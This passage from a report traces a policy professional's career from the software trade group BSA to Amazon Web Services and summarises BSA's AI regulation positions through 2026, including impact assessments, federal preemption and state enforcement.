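Section 512 protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement. One condition is that they accommodate any "standard technical measures" on which copyright owners and service providers have broadly agreed. In more than 20 years they had agreed on none. BSA blamed the law for treating internet access providers, search engines and hosting services alike, and argued that filters for detecting infringement suit only a few of them. Business cloud services often cannot see what their customers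 store, and requiring them to look could weaken encryption and security. BSA preferred the European approach, which exempts such services. A month earlier, Troncoso had similarly pointed out to NIST that AI vendors may know little about how their customers use a system.

Watson's signature on the NIST comments of 28 September 2022 suggests that Troncoso had left BSA by then, though he could have stayed and moved to other subjects. The earliest dated evidence of his next job is CNAS (2023), which listed him under Amazon Web Services on 30 November 2023. He therefore changed employers in the 18 months before that listing, probably in the first four.

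### Amazon Web Services

The CNAS page announced the think tank's AI Governance Forum, which brought together people from government, industry and universities to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, chaired it. Troncoso was one of more than 20 members, alongside staff of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. His undated CNAS biography gives his title as Principal, Global AI Policy. It lists his role at BSA as "director for policy", a lower rank than the one on his last filings there.

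No description of his own duties is public, but Amazon's advertisement for a similarly named post, *Principal, AWS Global AI Public Policy, AWS Global AI/ML Policy*, gives some idea of the work. That job involves developing AI policy positions, running campaigns in several countries and analysing the risks and opportunities that AI policy creates for the business. Amazon does not appear in BSA's membership lists from 2022, but its cloud division also sells AI services to other companies, so the division of duties between developer and deployer matters to Amazon for much the same reasons as to BSA's members.

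A conference programme lists Troncoso as a speaker at a session at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. According to ENS's *Securing the Future of AI*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Amazon had joined in 2024, organised the session to discuss how to align different frameworks for AI safety and security. This subject was broader than the bias assessments he had promoted at BSA. Other listed speakers came from Google DeepMind and from METR, which evaluates AI models.

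The programme does not include what Troncoso said in Paris, and the CNAS announcement quotes only Krishnamoorthi and Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies. These documents show where he worked but not which policies he supported there. The Paris listing is the latest dated evidence of his job at Amazon, so it is uncertain whether he still holds it in December 2026.

### BSA's AI policy in 2026

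Watson now has Troncoso's old title at BSA. The BSA staff biography *Shaundra Watson* describes a global policy job with an emphasis on AI, and Watson signed the July 2026 letter to the Senate committee. Pensyl presents BSA's positions to state legislatures. The undated IAPP profile *Kate Goodloe* lists AI among the subjects handled by Goodloe, a BSA policy official and managing director whose main field is privacy.

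BSA still asks for most of what Troncoso requested in 2022. Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, told an Illinois Senate subcommittee on 9 April that the law should require both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments. The White House letter had used the weaker word "encourage". She recommended NIST's framework as one way for companies to set up risk management programmes, which BSA also wants to make compulsory. As in 2022, BSA wants the rules to focus on systems that help decide matters such as housing, healthcare and jobs, and to give each company duties that fit its role. It now adds a third role, for companies that build someone else's model into their own product. BSA also now makes a full argument against third-party audits, whereas in 2022 it made only a modest request about the word "auditors".

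The larger changes concern who makes and enforces the rules. BSA now prefers a single national law, and in July it asked Congress to override corresponding state requirements. Pensyl told the Illinois senators that until one passes, only the state attorney general should enforce an AI law, so that companies don't face conflicting interpretations from different courts. She also opposed strict liability, under which a developer could have to pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

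In 2022, BSA wanted impact assessments and also requested a review of civil rights law and the agencies that enforce it. Pensyl's Illinois testimony does not repeat the request for a review. Spyropoulos proposed something similar at the New York hearing, asking the attorney general to examine the state's discrimination laws for gaps, but he offered this as an alternative to the AI bill.
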